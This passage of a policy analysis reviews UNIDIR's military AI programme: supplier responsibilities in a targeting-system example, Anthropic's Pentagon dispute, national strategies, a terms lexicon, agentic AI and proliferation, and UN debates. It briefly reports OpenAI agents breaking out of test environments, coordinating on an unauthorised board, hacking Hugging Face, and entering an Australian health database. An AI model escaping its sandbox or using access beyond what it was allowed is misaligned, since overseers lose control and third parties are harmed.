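Suppose an AI company licenses a general-purpose language model to a defence contractor. The contractor adapts the model to read intercepted phone calls, combines it with software that analyses drone video, and sells an army a system that ranks vehicles for attack. Farmers in the area where the army is fighting use a word for irrigation pipes that means "rockets" in the standard language. When a farmer rings his brother to say he is bringing the pipes, the system ranks his lorry first.

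The table lists suggested tasks for each of the three organisations, based on the Guiding Principles, humanitarian law and ordinary good practice. UNIDIR's final guidelines may divide the work differently.

| Stage | AI company | Contractor | Army |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Decide which military uses to allow, and record what the model does badly | Show officers the original call and video beside each recommendation | Explain where and for what it will use the system |
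| Testing | Test the model for general weaknesses, such as rare dialects | Test the whole system on calls and vehicles from the region | Repeat the tests independently and review the system's legality |
| Sale | Find out who the final customer is and what it plans to do | Pass on the AI company's warnings with its own test results | Put the required performance and limits into the contract |
| Deployment | Look for signs of misuse, as far as secrecy allows | Train officers to recognise likely errors | Make sure officers have time to reject a target |
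| Support after the sale | Tell customers about new faults | Test the system again after each update | Report mistakes, and suspend the system if they continue |

The AI company, which knows the most about the model but the least about the war, could warn that the model struggles with rarely written dialects. It could not be expected to know the farmers' word for pipes. The contractor could have found the problem by testing the system with local speakers. The army knew where it would fight and should have insisted on such a test before letting officers act on the system's output.

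The AI company's responsibility would also depend on what it knew and did. If its engineers helped adapt the model for targeting and ignored poor results in the dialect, it probably contributed to the harm. If it sold the contractor ordinary access and did not know the final use, its connection to the harm would be much weaker. Companies could therefore be tempted to ask their customers as few questions as possible. The Guiding Principles discourage this by saying that companies should look for risks in their business relationships. UNIDIR could strengthen the point by specifying which questions a seller has to ask.

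The AI company might also release an update to the model that does better on general tests but worse in the dialect. If the contractor installed it without repeating the local test, officers could learn little from the army's earlier results about the system they were now using. UNIDIR mentions maintenance and support after deployment among the decisions that affect reliability. Guidance on them could be especially useful, since buyers may assume that a system that passed its tests will keep working as before.

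After-sale support also brings employees closer to the fighting. An engineer who fixes a software fault from an office at home is in a very different position from one who adjusts the ranking of targets during an operation. Lawyers could argue that the engineer adjusting targets is taking a direct part in hostilities and may lawfully be attacked. A company should agree on these roles with the army before it sends anyone.

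Some critics want to stop such sales. At the informal exchanges, Privacy International (2026) called for a moratorium on AI systems for the use of force, including decision-support systems like this one, until states have agreed on the necessary rules and safeguards. UNIDIR assumes in its project that companies will keep selling to armies, and it tries to improve how they do it.

### Which companies support the Framework?

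UNIDIR names Microsoft, Hitachi America and the Japan Defense Technology Foundation as contributors to the drafting of the guidelines. Others have asked it not to list them. Contributing doesn't imply endorsement or commit a company to anything. Palantir, Helsing and Kongsberg, whose employees spoke at UNIDIR's 2026 conference, are not on the list, although any of them may be contributing anonymously.

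Companies have little reason to attack guidelines they are free to ignore, so their absence from the debate may be a better sign of how they feel about outside rules. Joris and colleagues noticed that most of the big technology companies supplying armies took no active part in the informal exchanges, though these were open to industry. The Framework would matter much less if the companies with the largest military contracts also stayed away from it.

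Afina acknowledges in her 2026 study that Microsoft also helps fund the UNIDIR programme drafting the Framework. Outsiders cannot see what Microsoft or the anonymous contributors have proposed.

Like UNIDIR, SIPRI has brought states and companies together, holding a closed dialogue on 9 and 10 September about how they could cooperate to keep military AI lawful (SIPRI, 2026). If UNIDIR and SIPRI publish separate advice, companies may choose whichever is easier to follow.

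### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Leading AI companies also write their own policies on military use, and can change them whenever they like. Google, for example, promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons and dropped the promise in February 2025. *When algorithms go to war*, a 2026 report by Privacy International with the Dutch peace organisation PAX, reports as a main finding that companies have abandoned their own ethical and legal red lines.

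Anthropic has kept two of its limits by refusing to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. It argues that AI is not yet reliable enough for the weapons and that the surveillance would violate fundamental rights. The Pentagon demanded permission for every lawful use, according to Open Magazine's *THE CLAUDE WAR*. After months of failed negotiations, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a risk to the military supply chain in March 2026. Anthropic says this has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, Reuters reports in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

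Hegseth had made the two designations under different laws, and the courts have ruled differently on them. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down one as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety. Her ruling still let the Pentagon reject the company's terms and choose another supplier, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (in the newsletter Popular AI, 2026). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted Hegseth's argument that a model with too many restrictions might shut down unexpectedly and cause an important operation to fail.

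Anthropic then asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted in November that the court would probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

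Anthropic's concern about reliability fits well with the Framework, since UNIDIR also treats testing and predictability as part of a supplier's responsibility. But the dispute also raises the question of whether a responsible company should ever refuse a lawful use, which UNIDIR has not answered and will find hard to avoid. If the guidelines recommend refusal in some cases, a company that follows them may lose its biggest customer to a competitor that doesn't. If they leave every such choice to the buyer, they will help companies build better targeting systems but not decide whether to sell them.

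A common standard could make it easier for a company to refuse a buyer's demands, because the buyer gains little by changing suppliers if they all insist on the same limits. This would work only if most of the leading companies adopted the standard and kept to it under pressure, and their record on voluntary promises gives little reason to expect that.

### Can voluntary guidelines change what companies do?

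A company that ignores a voluntary guideline pays no fine. It might advertise that it helped write the guideline while skipping the recommended tests. Companies can also weaken the text during drafting. For instance, a contractor could argue that testing with local speakers is impractical and persuade the other drafters to recommend it only "where appropriate".

Researchers call one form of this danger regulatory capture. SIPRI's *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (2026), by Alexander Blanchard and Laura Bruun, warns that industry's participation can slide into undue influence over policies, norms and standards. States have insisted that governance decisions belong to them alone, but Blanchard and Bruun argue that formal control does not guarantee independent decisions, because officials also need to know enough to set the terms on which companies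 take part. For example, if the only person at a meeting who knows how to test a language model works for the company that built it, officials may adopt that company's test.

UNIDIR needs companies' engineers to find out which tests are feasible, so it can't solve this by excluding companies. It could publish successive drafts and the companies' comments on them. Outsiders would then notice if a duty to test with local speakers disappeared, and could ask who had objected to it.

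Buyers can make voluntary rules enforceable by writing them into contracts. UNIDIR has this in mind, because it wants the Framework to show governments what responsible procurement looks like. The army in the example could require the contractor to test the system with local speakers, let an independent laboratory repeat the tests, and report serious faults within three days. It could also withhold part of the payment until the contractor complied, so that breaking the guideline would cost the contractor money.

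The drafters can start from Afina's 2026 study, which includes figures on which kinds of assurance matter most when buying different military AI systems. They can also use *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), a report SIPRI published in the same month that UNIDIR launched the Framework. Joris and colleagues also want governments to include human rights requirements in public contracts.

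Contracts have serious limits, however. They are only as strict as the buyer wants, and the Pentagon used its buying power to demand fewer restrictions from Anthropic. A small country may want strict terms but spend too little for a large supplier to accept them. It would have a better chance if several governments used the same clauses, which the Framework could provide. Even a strict contract mainly protects the organisations that sign it. If the army attacked the farmer's lorry, his family would probably never see the contract or be able to enforce it.

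Binding law could cover companies whose customers don't ask for safeguards. Joris and colleagues give two examples from general AI governance. The European Union's AI Act places duties directly on companies, while the Council of Europe's convention on AI requires governments to ensure that private actors respect its principles. Both show that states can regulate AI companies, but they are weaker precedents for military AI because the AI Act exempts systems supplied exclusively for military purposes and the convention does not cover national defence.

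According to Blanchard and Bruun, states have not yet decided what they want to achieve on military AI. States are due to discuss it in Geneva in 2027 and 2028, at dialogues that the First Committee approved on 30 October 2026. New binding rules for suppliers are therefore unlikely soon. A voluntary text need not delay such rules if governments treat it as a trial. UNIDIR could make the trial useful by adding model contract clauses to the text that are precise enough for a procurement officer to copy and a court to enforce.

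## What else does the Centre plan to produce, and how much has appeared?

The Centre's clearest result so far is a set of guidelines, published by UNIDIR in October 2026, for governments that want a national strategy on AI in defence. UNIDIR has also published papers on quantum technology and on lessons from cyber security. In early December its work on agentic AI and the spread of AI was still under way, and it had only recently announced a project on armed groups.

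### Guidance for national strategies

Besides the Industry Framework for companies, UNIDIR has written guidelines on national AI strategies for the governments that buy from them. Many countries have such a strategy, but most leave out the armed forces or barely mention them. UNIDIR wrote that only a handful had a section on security and defence, although the Secretary-General had urged states to develop national strategies on responsible AI. In response to this gap, UNIDIR released its *Draft Guidelines for the Development of a National Strategy on AI* (2024) in October 2024 for comment by governments and outside experts. The final version, *Guidelines for the Development of a National Strategy on AI* (2026), came out on 19 October 2026 and covers technical, legal and political questions.

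UNIDIR planned the guidelines to help with developing, adopting, carrying out and reviewing a strategy. A strategy can fail at any of these stages. Suppose a government wants to promise that its army will use AI only under responsible human command. While developing the strategy, officials would have to find out which AI systems the army already uses. Before adopting it, ministers would decide whether the promise also covers the intelligence service. Carrying it out would take a budget and an office that can stop purchases. A fixed review date would make the government return to the promise when the army wants to buy software that acts by itself.

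The guidelines took two years to go from draft to final text, a long time in this field, though the comments may have improved them. They were published at a good time, because the First Committee was meeting in New York and UNIDIR had planned an event there on national strategies. But most people who write defence strategies work in capitals, so delegates would have to send the guidelines home and persuade someone to use them.

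### The lexicon

UNIDIR has been promising a lexicon of AI security terms since 2024. It planned to introduce one during the First Committee's session in October and early November 2026, along with an online compendium of measures against improvised explosive devices. As of 18 November, UNIDIR's website listed the compendium among its digital tools, but not the AI lexicon, so diplomats may have seen the lexicon presented before they could consult it online. UNIDIR already runs a similar lexicon for outer space security.

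The term "human control" shows why a lexicon could be useful. A government might promise to keep its weapons under human control, and its army might then launch a munition that circles over a valley, searching for rocket launchers. After ten minutes, the munition loses its radio link with the operator, and then it detects a vehicle that matches its target profile. The government's promise could mean several things in this situation.

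| Possible meaning of "human control" | What the army must do | May the munition attack without a radio link? |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves each target | Keep a working link and give the operator time to judge | No |
| A person can stop the weapon at any time | Keep a working link and a reliable off switch | No |
| A person sets the target type, area and duration before launch | Study the area and test the munition in similar conditions | Yes, within those limits |

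Two governments could sign a text that requires "human control" and later sincerely accuse each other of breaking it. The elements that the expert group on autonomous weapons agreed in September 2026 don't clearly settle such a dispute. They include limits on targets, area and duration, which a munition may satisfy, and an off switch only where feasible.

A lexicon that recorded what each country means by a word would reveal the disagreement before anyone signed. Some diplomats may object, because a vague word is sometimes the only one that every delegation can accept. But armies need to know what the word requires before they launch a weapon, so vague wording only postpones the disagreement.

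States have the same problem with older terms. In July 2026 UNIDIR published a study of how governments interpret "attack" and "data" differently in cyber operations, and of the consequences. For example, a government that thinks an attack must cause physical damage may conclude that wiping a town's tax records is not an attack, and that the rules protecting civilians from attacks don't apply.

UNIDIR also has a Scenario Compendium on lethal autonomous weapons, which it introduced in a video on 17 September. Such scenarios can help negotiators see what a draft rule would mean in practice before they adopt it.

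### The Portal

The Portal is an online collection of national and international AI policies. An official who wants to know what neighbouring countries mean by "human control" can look up their published policies there instead of writing to each ministry. The Portal should complement the new guidelines, which set out questions for a government to consider, by showing how others have answered them.

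In October 2026 UNIDIR still called its portal the AI Policy Portal. By 18 November it had become the AI, Peace and Security Portal, which matches the Centre's name. The new name is not evidence that UNIDIR has added any policies to the portal.

The Portal can contain only what governments make public, so it will not include an army's classified rules on targeting. A published policy is also weak evidence of what soldiers do. Policies go out of date, so UNIDIR's staff will have to keep checking them.

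### Agentic AI

UNIDIR considers the ability to act independently and interact with each other the crucial feature of agentic AI systems, and advises policymakers not to worry too much about their technical design.

AI agents from different armies can interact in dangerous ways that no army can fully test for on its own. For example, two rival countries might both use AI agents to manage surveillance along their border. One agent detects a new radar and sends a drone to look at it. The other switches on two more radars to follow the drone, and the first responds by sending more drones. Both agents are following their instructions, but within minutes officers on each side see what looks like preparation for an attack.

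UNIDIR also sees possible benefits, such as faster and more precise operations when people have too much information to process, though the same speed leaves officers less time to step in.

UNIDIR's work on agentic AI has so far included several events and an introductory video. It held one event at the UN in New York on 31 October 2025 with the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, on possible forms of governance. The subject was also on the programme of the June 2026 conference, and the video followed on 14 July. These help diplomats who are new to the subject, but an army deciding which tasks to give an AI agent needs more detailed advice.

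Other researchers are already publishing such work. In *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI*, Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy urges organisations to balance autonomy against security, and regulators to act before anyone deploys the technology at scale. Companies now use AI agents widely, so governments have little time left to do that. UNIDIR would add more by studying how agents from rival armies might affect each other than by writing another general list of risks. It is well placed to do this because it has contacts in many of the countries concerned.

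### The spread of AI capabilities

In August 2025 UNIDIR announced a research project on how AI capabilities reach malicious users and what governments can do about it. UNIDIR's *Countering the proliferation of artificial intelligence* (2025) explains that the project looks beyond autonomous weapons, which diplomats usually focus on. For example, the expert group's guiding principles of 2019 mention the risk that terrorists could acquire such weapons. In December 2024 the General Assembly expressed concern about the spread of AI to non-state groups.

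The project begins by breaking AI down into what people need to build and use it, including software, hardware, data and skills. Researchers can then look for the points where a capability could reach the wrong people. UNIDIR chose two case studies: the conversion of commercial drones for combat and the malicious use of large language models, especially open-source ones.

These cases probably need different controls. Governments can require a licence to export a drone, and investigators may be able to trace it to a seller, but a developer cannot take back a published language model. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can at least close the account of a customer who misuses it.

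UNIDIR scheduled the policy half of the project for 2026. Its researchers are to examine whether export controls and information-sharing agreements can be adapted to AI, and where law enforcement falls short. Jurisdiction is one difficulty they plan to study. An armed group in one country might use a model from a company in another, running on servers in a third, and all three governments might lack the power to investigate the whole case. UNIDIR has promised recommendations for governments, international bodies and companies.

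UNIDIR scheduled a presentation of the case studies at the UN for October 2025 and planned to discuss AI and non-proliferation there again a year later. None of the nine latest publications on its home page on 30 September 2026 dealt with the spread of AI, so the recommendations had probably not appeared by then. They will be difficult to write because strict limits on open models might keep some models away from armed groups, but would also take them away from researchers and from poorer countries that want to adapt AI to their own languages and needs.

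### Misuse by armed groups

On 20 October 2026, Geiss announced the initiative to address the risks of armed groups using AI, ABC News reported. The United Nations had already observed, in a 2025 report to the General Assembly, that military AI's versatility makes it increasingly attractive to non-state actors as well as to states.

The new initiative overlaps with the proliferation project, and UNIDIR could use each to check the other. The proliferation researchers can suggest where governments or companies might block access, and the researchers studying armed groups can check whether the groups depend on those sources. If the groups mostly use ordinary commercial services to organise supplies, for example, better checks by the companies would help more than new export controls on military equipment. The likely users of such findings include interior ministries, peacekeeping missions and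 AI companies, which don't usually attend disarmament meetings, so UNIDIR could use the Forum to bring them together.

### Links with cyber and biological security

In 2015 a UN expert group recommended eleven voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. UNIDIR's *From Cyberspace to AI*, published on 18 September 2026, draws lessons from such norms for future talks on military AI, including on cooperation, accountability and confidence-building. Its obvious readers are the diplomats who will attend the UN dialogues on military AI in 2027 and 2028.

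One of the cyber norms encourages states to report weaknesses in software responsibly and to share remedies. Under a similar norm for military AI, an army that discovered its image-recognition software fails to recognise ambulances in snow would warn another army that had bought the same software. States have continued to hack one another since they accepted the cyber norms, so diplomats who borrow them should ask which ones governments have followed, and why.

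UNIDIR's work on biological security has mainly consisted of meetings. One of its webinars before the June 2026 conference covered the subject, and it scheduled three events for August on the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. AI can speed up the search for vaccines, but it might also give dangerous knowledge to people who want to cause harm. The Convention has no inspectors, which makes it harder for governments to notice new risks early. One of the August events covered how the treaty's members could design a mechanism for scientific advice that might alert them when a new AI tool changes what people with little training can do.

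### Quantum technology and AI

UNIDIR published *Entangled Frontiers* by Wenting He (2026) on 23 July. *Entangled Frontiers* introduces what armies might gain from combining AI with quantum technology, for people who work on international security and technologists interested in defence. Quantum computers and sensors use the behaviour of matter at very small scales. They are extremely sensitive to disturbances, and AI can help correct the resulting errors.

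Navigation is likely to be one of the first military uses. A ship could carry a quantum sensor that detects tiny variations in the Earth's magnetic field. AI would remove the background noise and compare the result with a magnetic map to find the ship's position, even if an enemy is jamming satellite signals. Companies already sell such systems. An enemy could also use similar sensors to look for hidden vessels and aircraft.

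Quantum computing is much further from practical use. Today's best superconducting processors make errors in roughly 0.1 to 1 per cent of their basic two-qubit operations. Useful work in chemistry would probably require a rate of about 0.0001 per cent, which is at least a thousand times lower. AI might help engineers reduce errors by recognising patterns in them. Quantum computers might also improve some kinds of machine learning, but no quantum model has outperformed the best ordinary AI in a real-world demonstration. Moving large amounts of data into and out of quantum memory is also slow.

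If the two technologies do mature together, Wenting He expects them to worsen some existing problems of military AI. Commanders could find the systems even harder to predict and explain, and investigators could find it harder to decide who was responsible for a mistake. The paper recommends continued monitoring and proposes no rules, which is sensible while most military uses are speculative. Encryption is the most urgent issue for a small defence ministry. Large quantum computers could break widely used codes, but ministries can already start switching to codes that should resist such computers.

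### Training

UNIDIR (2026) offers a Women in AI Fellowship to counter the "chronic under-representation of women in international security processes". It published the fellowship's page on 19 June, two days after it launched the Centre. The fellowship is one of seven courses, fellowships and briefings listed by the UNIDIR Academy. Others cover disarmament in general, space, cyber operations and biological weapons. Only the fellowship has AI in its title, though some of the others may include sessions on AI.

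UNIDIR's home page lists more than 20,000 event participants for the whole institute. That figure includes people at events on other topics, such as cluster munitions and outer space, so it doesn't show how many officials have learned about AI. Separate figures for each course, with the participants' countries and a follow-up a year later, would show whether the training reaches governments with the least expertise and whether they use it.

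The content of the training matters as much as the number of people trained. Most states will buy or license military AI rather than develop it. Argüello (2026) argues that they need practical skills in evaluating, supervising and eventually retiring these systems, which generic courses do not provide.

An exercise on a supplier's test report could teach one of these skills. Suppose a company advertises targeting software as 98 per cent accurate after testing it on 1,000 pictures, 20 of which show rocket launchers. Software that never detected a launcher would get the same score, because it would be right about the other 980 pictures. An official who has worked through this example will know to ask how many launchers the software missed and how many farm lorries it mistook for launchers.

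### The first six months

On 18 November UNIDIR advertised an event to review the Centre's progress and activities after six months and to present ways to take part. The Centre will be six months old on 17 December. Because UNIDIR runs the Centre, its review will probably emphasise successes. The event would be more informative if UNIDIR also explained which work is late and which would have happened without the Centre.

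Much of the work falls into the last group. UNIDIR had drafted the national guidelines, promised the lexicon and started the proliferation project before it launched the Centre. The quantum paper builds on webinars from November 2025, and its acknowledgements credit the Security and Technology Programme. Finishing these projects is useful, but it is too early to tell how much the Centre itself has added. The initiative on armed groups will be a better test of the Centre's contribution, because UNIDIR announced it after the launch.

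| Promise or project | Intended or likely users | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines on national strategies | Governments and their advisers | Published on 19 October |
| AI security lexicon | Diplomats, officials and military lawyers | Introduction planned for the First Committee; not among the website's digital tools on 18 November |
| The Portal | Officials and researchers | Online, with a new name by November |
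| Industry Framework | Companies and military buyers | Still a draft in late October |
| Research on agentic AI | Diplomats and armed forces | Events and an introductory video |
| Research on the spread of AI | Governments, international bodies and companies | Under way since August 2025, with policy recommendations promised |
| Initiative on armed groups | Governments, peacekeepers and companies | Announced on 20 October |
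| Research on links with cyber security | Diplomats | Paper published on 18 September |
| Work on AI and biological risks | Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention | Meetings |
| Paper on quantum technology and AI | Security specialists and technologists | Published on 23 July |
| Women in AI Fellowship | Women in international security | On offer through the UNIDIR Academy |
| Six-month review | Governments and others interested in the Centre | Event advertised on 18 November |

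## Can the Centre influence what states decide?

The Centre has no vote in any negotiation, so it can influence a decision only if officials use its work. Officials have used UNIDIR's work in other fields, most clearly in cyber security. The main obstacle with military AI is political. In autumn 2026 most states voted for negotiations on autonomous weapons, while the United States and Russia resisted new international rules.

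### How advice reaches a decision

The Centre could influence an agreement most directly by helping to write it. UNIDIR was the consultant to the UN expert group that recommended eleven cyber norms in 2015, and the group thanked UNIDIR in its report. The General Assembly later called on all states to be guided by that report. When two delegations cannot agree on a sentence, a consultant can suggest wording that both might accept. Diplomats clearly used UNIDIR's help, though it is hard to tell which norms would have been worded differently without it. The Centre would need a similar role in the talks on military AI, which only states or the chairs they choose can give it.

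Briefing delegates is easier to arrange but usually has less effect. UNIDIR researchers briefed a UN working group on threats in space in 2022 and 2023, but the group ended without agreeing on a report. Explaining how a satellite might be attacked couldn't settle a political dispute over which rules to adopt.

UNIDIR also competes with other institutes for delegates' attention. SIPRI helped organise three events during the First Committee's session in October, including one on space and nuclear weapons (SIPRI, 2026). Robert in den Bosch, who had chaired the expert group on autonomous weapons, opened that event, and UNIDIR's Andrey Baklitskiy was on the panel. UNIDIR evidently has access to the people who run negotiations, but delegates may listen with interest and then follow instructions their governments sent weeks earlier.

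Definitions can influence talks for longer than a briefing does, because delegates keep using a term after they forget who explained it. UNIDIR has promised a lexicon on AI, which it could model on its lexicon for space security. But a lexicon affects a decision only when delegates use it, for example when one notices that "human control" means two different things in a draft and persuades the others to choose one.

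The Centre could help ministries with national policy without waiting for rival states to agree. UNIDIR has worked with several African governments, including Ghana's and Sierra Leone's, to assess how they manage weapons and ammunition. Officials from different agencies examined their own laws and practices together and identified what to improve. The Centre could do something similar for military AI. If officials found that nobody had the authority to suspend a failing system, they could correct this even if the talks in Geneva produced no agreement.

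The Centre could also keep people in contact when official talks stop. In 2017 a later UN expert group on cyber security failed to agree on a report. UNIDIR kept holding conferences on the subject, but the talks resumed only because the General Assembly voted in December 2018 to create two new groups, one proposed by Russia and one by the United States. The Centre could play the same limited role if the talks on autonomous weapons fail in 2028.

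### The Security Council briefing of September 2026

On 23 September 2026, France, which held the Security Council's presidency that month, convened a briefing on frontier AI (the most advanced models). *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a commentary from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, describes it as the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including the loss of human control. In the General Assembly's general debate that session, 128 of 194 speakers mentioned AI, up from five speakers four years earlier.

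Recent accidents had made the danger less hypothetical. In July a swarm of AI agents built by OpenAI had broken out of its test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. France argued that AI also makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain, which would make it a matter for the Council.

The invited experts asked for several things the Centre might help provide. Yoshua Bengio wanted a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for common standards for measuring what models can do. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with narrow agreements every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological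 weapons. A research institute can do useful work on a definition or a testing method before governments agree on what rules should follow.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected the idea that rapid progress was a reason to pause. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a Xinhua report by 尚 and 谭 (2026), covers his remarks and those of France's foreign minister, who urged states to make rules together within the UN.

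Kratsios's warning is awkward for UNIDIR, which describes the Centre as a platform for "advancing AI governance". American officials may be more comfortable with Geiss's assurance that he does not want a single framework. The warning also leaves room for cooperation on particular problems. For instance, a shared method for testing whether targeting software recognises ambulances would not give the UN any power over American companies.

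China's ambassador, Fu Cong, instead called for international unity and for giving development and security equal weight. At another Council debate, on 24 November, he said the UN should be the main channel for governing technology worldwide. He also objected to technological barriers and to defining national security too broadly, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026).

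China's support for the UN is better evidence that it will take part in UN talks than that it will make concessions there, such as accepting strict limits on its own army. At the informal exchanges in June, its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, called the military use of AI an irreversible trend and said responsible use was important for common security, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026). A government can hold both views and still oppose a rule that would stop it from fielding a particular weapon.

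Russia's representative argued in September that people must stay in control of AI, but that each state should decide for itself how to ensure this. He wanted international dialogue to be inclusive, based on consensus and between governments. The Forum only partly meets these conditions, because companies and campaigners can also join.

The Security Council can make decisions that bind every UN member, but the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France can each veto them. Two of the five oppose international controls, so the Council is very unlikely to adopt binding rules on AI for now. The Centre has a better chance of influencing work that does not need the Council's approval.

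### The proposed US–China alert system

The proposal for the United States and China to warn each other of dangerous AI incidents is one such case. In October, Geiss cited it as a sign that worry about AI was shared across geopolitical divides and was prompting major powers to act. It is not entirely clear how far the two governments have got, as the Center on International Cooperation called the arrangement a "deal" on 8 October, but ABC News called it a proposal on 20 October.

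An event in Australia shows why an alert could be useful. On the day of the Council's September briefing, the Australian prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. Australia is an American ally, but if a similar agent had entered a Chinese military hospital's network, officials in Beijing might have suspected an American intelligence operation and prepared to retaliate. Washington could send an early message naming the company, giving the time of the intrusion and explaining what the agent had originally been trying to do.

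The message would help only if the company noticed the intrusion and told its government promptly. The two governments would also need to agree in advance on which incidents to report, because officials would soon start ignoring alerts if they received one for every minor fault. And Beijing would have to believe the message, even though a government that had sent the agent to spy could also call it an accident.

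UNIDIR could help with the definition, since its experts already know that Chinese and American officials can misunderstand each other over "AI safety" and "AI security". It could also use its contacts in both countries to run an exercise in which former officials on each side receive an ambiguous alert, decide what they would tell their leaders, and then compare their answers. This would show which details an alert needs to contain before a crisis occurs in which someone has to rely on one.

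The United States and China may prefer to do this work without the UN. They don't need permission from other states, and two governments can share sensitive information more easily than 193. But an arrangement between them would leave Australia and all other countries without a similar warning. The Centre might be more useful if it adapted whatever the two powers agree on so that other countries can use it.

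### The votes in New York and the outcome in Geneva

Most states are willing to go further than the United States or Russia on autonomous weapons. In 2025, the UN General Assembly's First Committee voted 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, for a resolution asking the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons to finish the elements of an instrument with a view to future negotiations (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2025). The 2026 resolution called for the negotiations themselves, yet support rose to 163 states (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*) and the number of opponents stayed at five.

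The Convention's review conference a few weeks later did not repeat the vote's result. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported that a dispute over observers' rights delayed the conference's opening. The consensus rule, which the Centre's research cannot change, then let a few opponents postpone the question of binding rules until 2028.

The First Committee's decision of 30 October on military AI gives the Centre a better chance to influence states. States will discuss the subject at dialogues in Geneva in 2027 and 2028, so UNIDIR knows roughly when diplomats will need its work and will not have to travel to meet them. The dialogues are also at an early stage, and delegations have fewer fixed positions to defend than they do on autonomous weapons. The Centre should publish its lexicon before the first dialogue if it wants the lexicon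 to affect the discussion.

On 25 November the Second Committee, which deals with economic and development questions, approved a draft on the UN's role in discussing non-military AI by only 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reported objections from both the United States and the European Union. Several EU members were nevertheless among the strongest supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons. Governments evidently judge each proposal separately, so the Centre cannot assume that a country that wants the UN to regulate weapons will also welcome a larger UN role in AI generally.

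### The case for a treaty, and the fear of delay

Supporters of a treaty argue that voluntary promises are weakest in war, when they are most needed. An army that is losing can drop a national policy overnight, while breaking a treaty at least exposes its government to legal claims and pressure from the other parties. A treaty would also give companies and officers one set of rules to follow. Compliance would be hard to verify, though, because inspectors would struggle to find out which software a drone was running.

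Guterres had called for negotiations on a binding agreement to begin by 2026. He repeated the call in the Security Council on 24 November, when he said that today's wars have become proving grounds for AI-enabled targeting, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He leaves office at the end of the year, so treaty supporters will lose a prominent ally unless his successor also backs a treaty.

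The result in Geneva made the campaigners more impatient. In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International called it "pushing the can down the road", and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complained that states had settled for talking about the weapons for a fourteenth year. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement, though she accepted that others might see the glass as half empty.

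Someone who shares the campaigners' view could think the Centre hinders negotiations. A government that blocks negotiations could join the Forum, send an expert to every conference and claim to take the danger seriously. More meetings would also take up time that small delegations might otherwise spend preparing for the negotiations.

The risk of delay is real, but the Centre is probably not a major cause of it. States were already postponing a decision for years before the Centre existed, and those that oppose a treaty could still use the consensus rule to block one if it closed. UNIDIR can reduce the risk by timing its meetings to support official talks and by reporting disagreements plainly, since a summary that mentions only "constructive exchanges" would help a government appear active while it delays.

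Treaty supporters could use the Centre to improve a draft. Suppose they want a rule that an operator must be able to switch off a weapon. UNIDIR could ask officers and engineers what happens when an enemy jams the radio link, and whether the weapon should then return, crash or carry on. The answers could help supporters close a loophole before their opponents found it.

They might also give up on consensus. Governments negotiated the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions outside the Convention, and the United States, Russia and China have not joined either treaty. A similar process on autonomous weapons could move faster and would put pressure on states that stayed out, but the resulting treaty would probably not bind the largest armies. UNIDIR would then face a difficult choice about whether to help, because its expertise would be valuable to the negotiators but some of its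 donors might see any help as taking sides.

### The case for voluntary norms, or for no new rules

Voluntary norms offer the speed and flexibility that the United States values, and they can attract states that would never ratify a treaty. Their weakness is that a government can publicly praise a shared testing checklist and then ignore it.

Governments that prefer voluntary norms could get a lot from the Centre because most of its planned products are voluntary. They could use its guidelines for national strategies, compare their testing methods at its meetings and borrow clauses from the Industry Framework. If the products are good, the Centre may unintentionally strengthen the argument that states can manage without a treaty. But practical experience can also help negotiators later. If twenty armies have used the same test for several years, diplomats will know whether it works before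 considering making it compulsory.

Russia goes further and sees no convincing case for new restrictions on autonomous weapons. A government with this view might fear that it would obey a rule while a rival secretly broke it. That fear is reasonable where nobody can verify compliance, and supporters of new rules need to offer more than an appeal to trust. But it does not justify rejecting every measure. Two armies can benefit from telling each other about a drone that has strayed across a border, even if neither can inspect the other's software.

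Such governments may still want to take part in the Centre's work. They could learn what others are planning, explain their own definitions and object early to ideas they dislike. Their participation is useful to UNIDIR because discussions held only among supporters of new rules would leave out the governments that can block those rules. But UNIDIR might avoid awkward subjects to keep them involved. It would do better to publish the disagreement, with each side's reasons, and let these governments respond.

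China might have different priorities, such as training for developing countries, whose votes matter in the General Assembly, and a place to challenge American export controls. UNIDIR could examine how such controls affect security and access to technology, as long as it gave the governments that impose them an equal chance to explain their reasons.

### What would count as influence?

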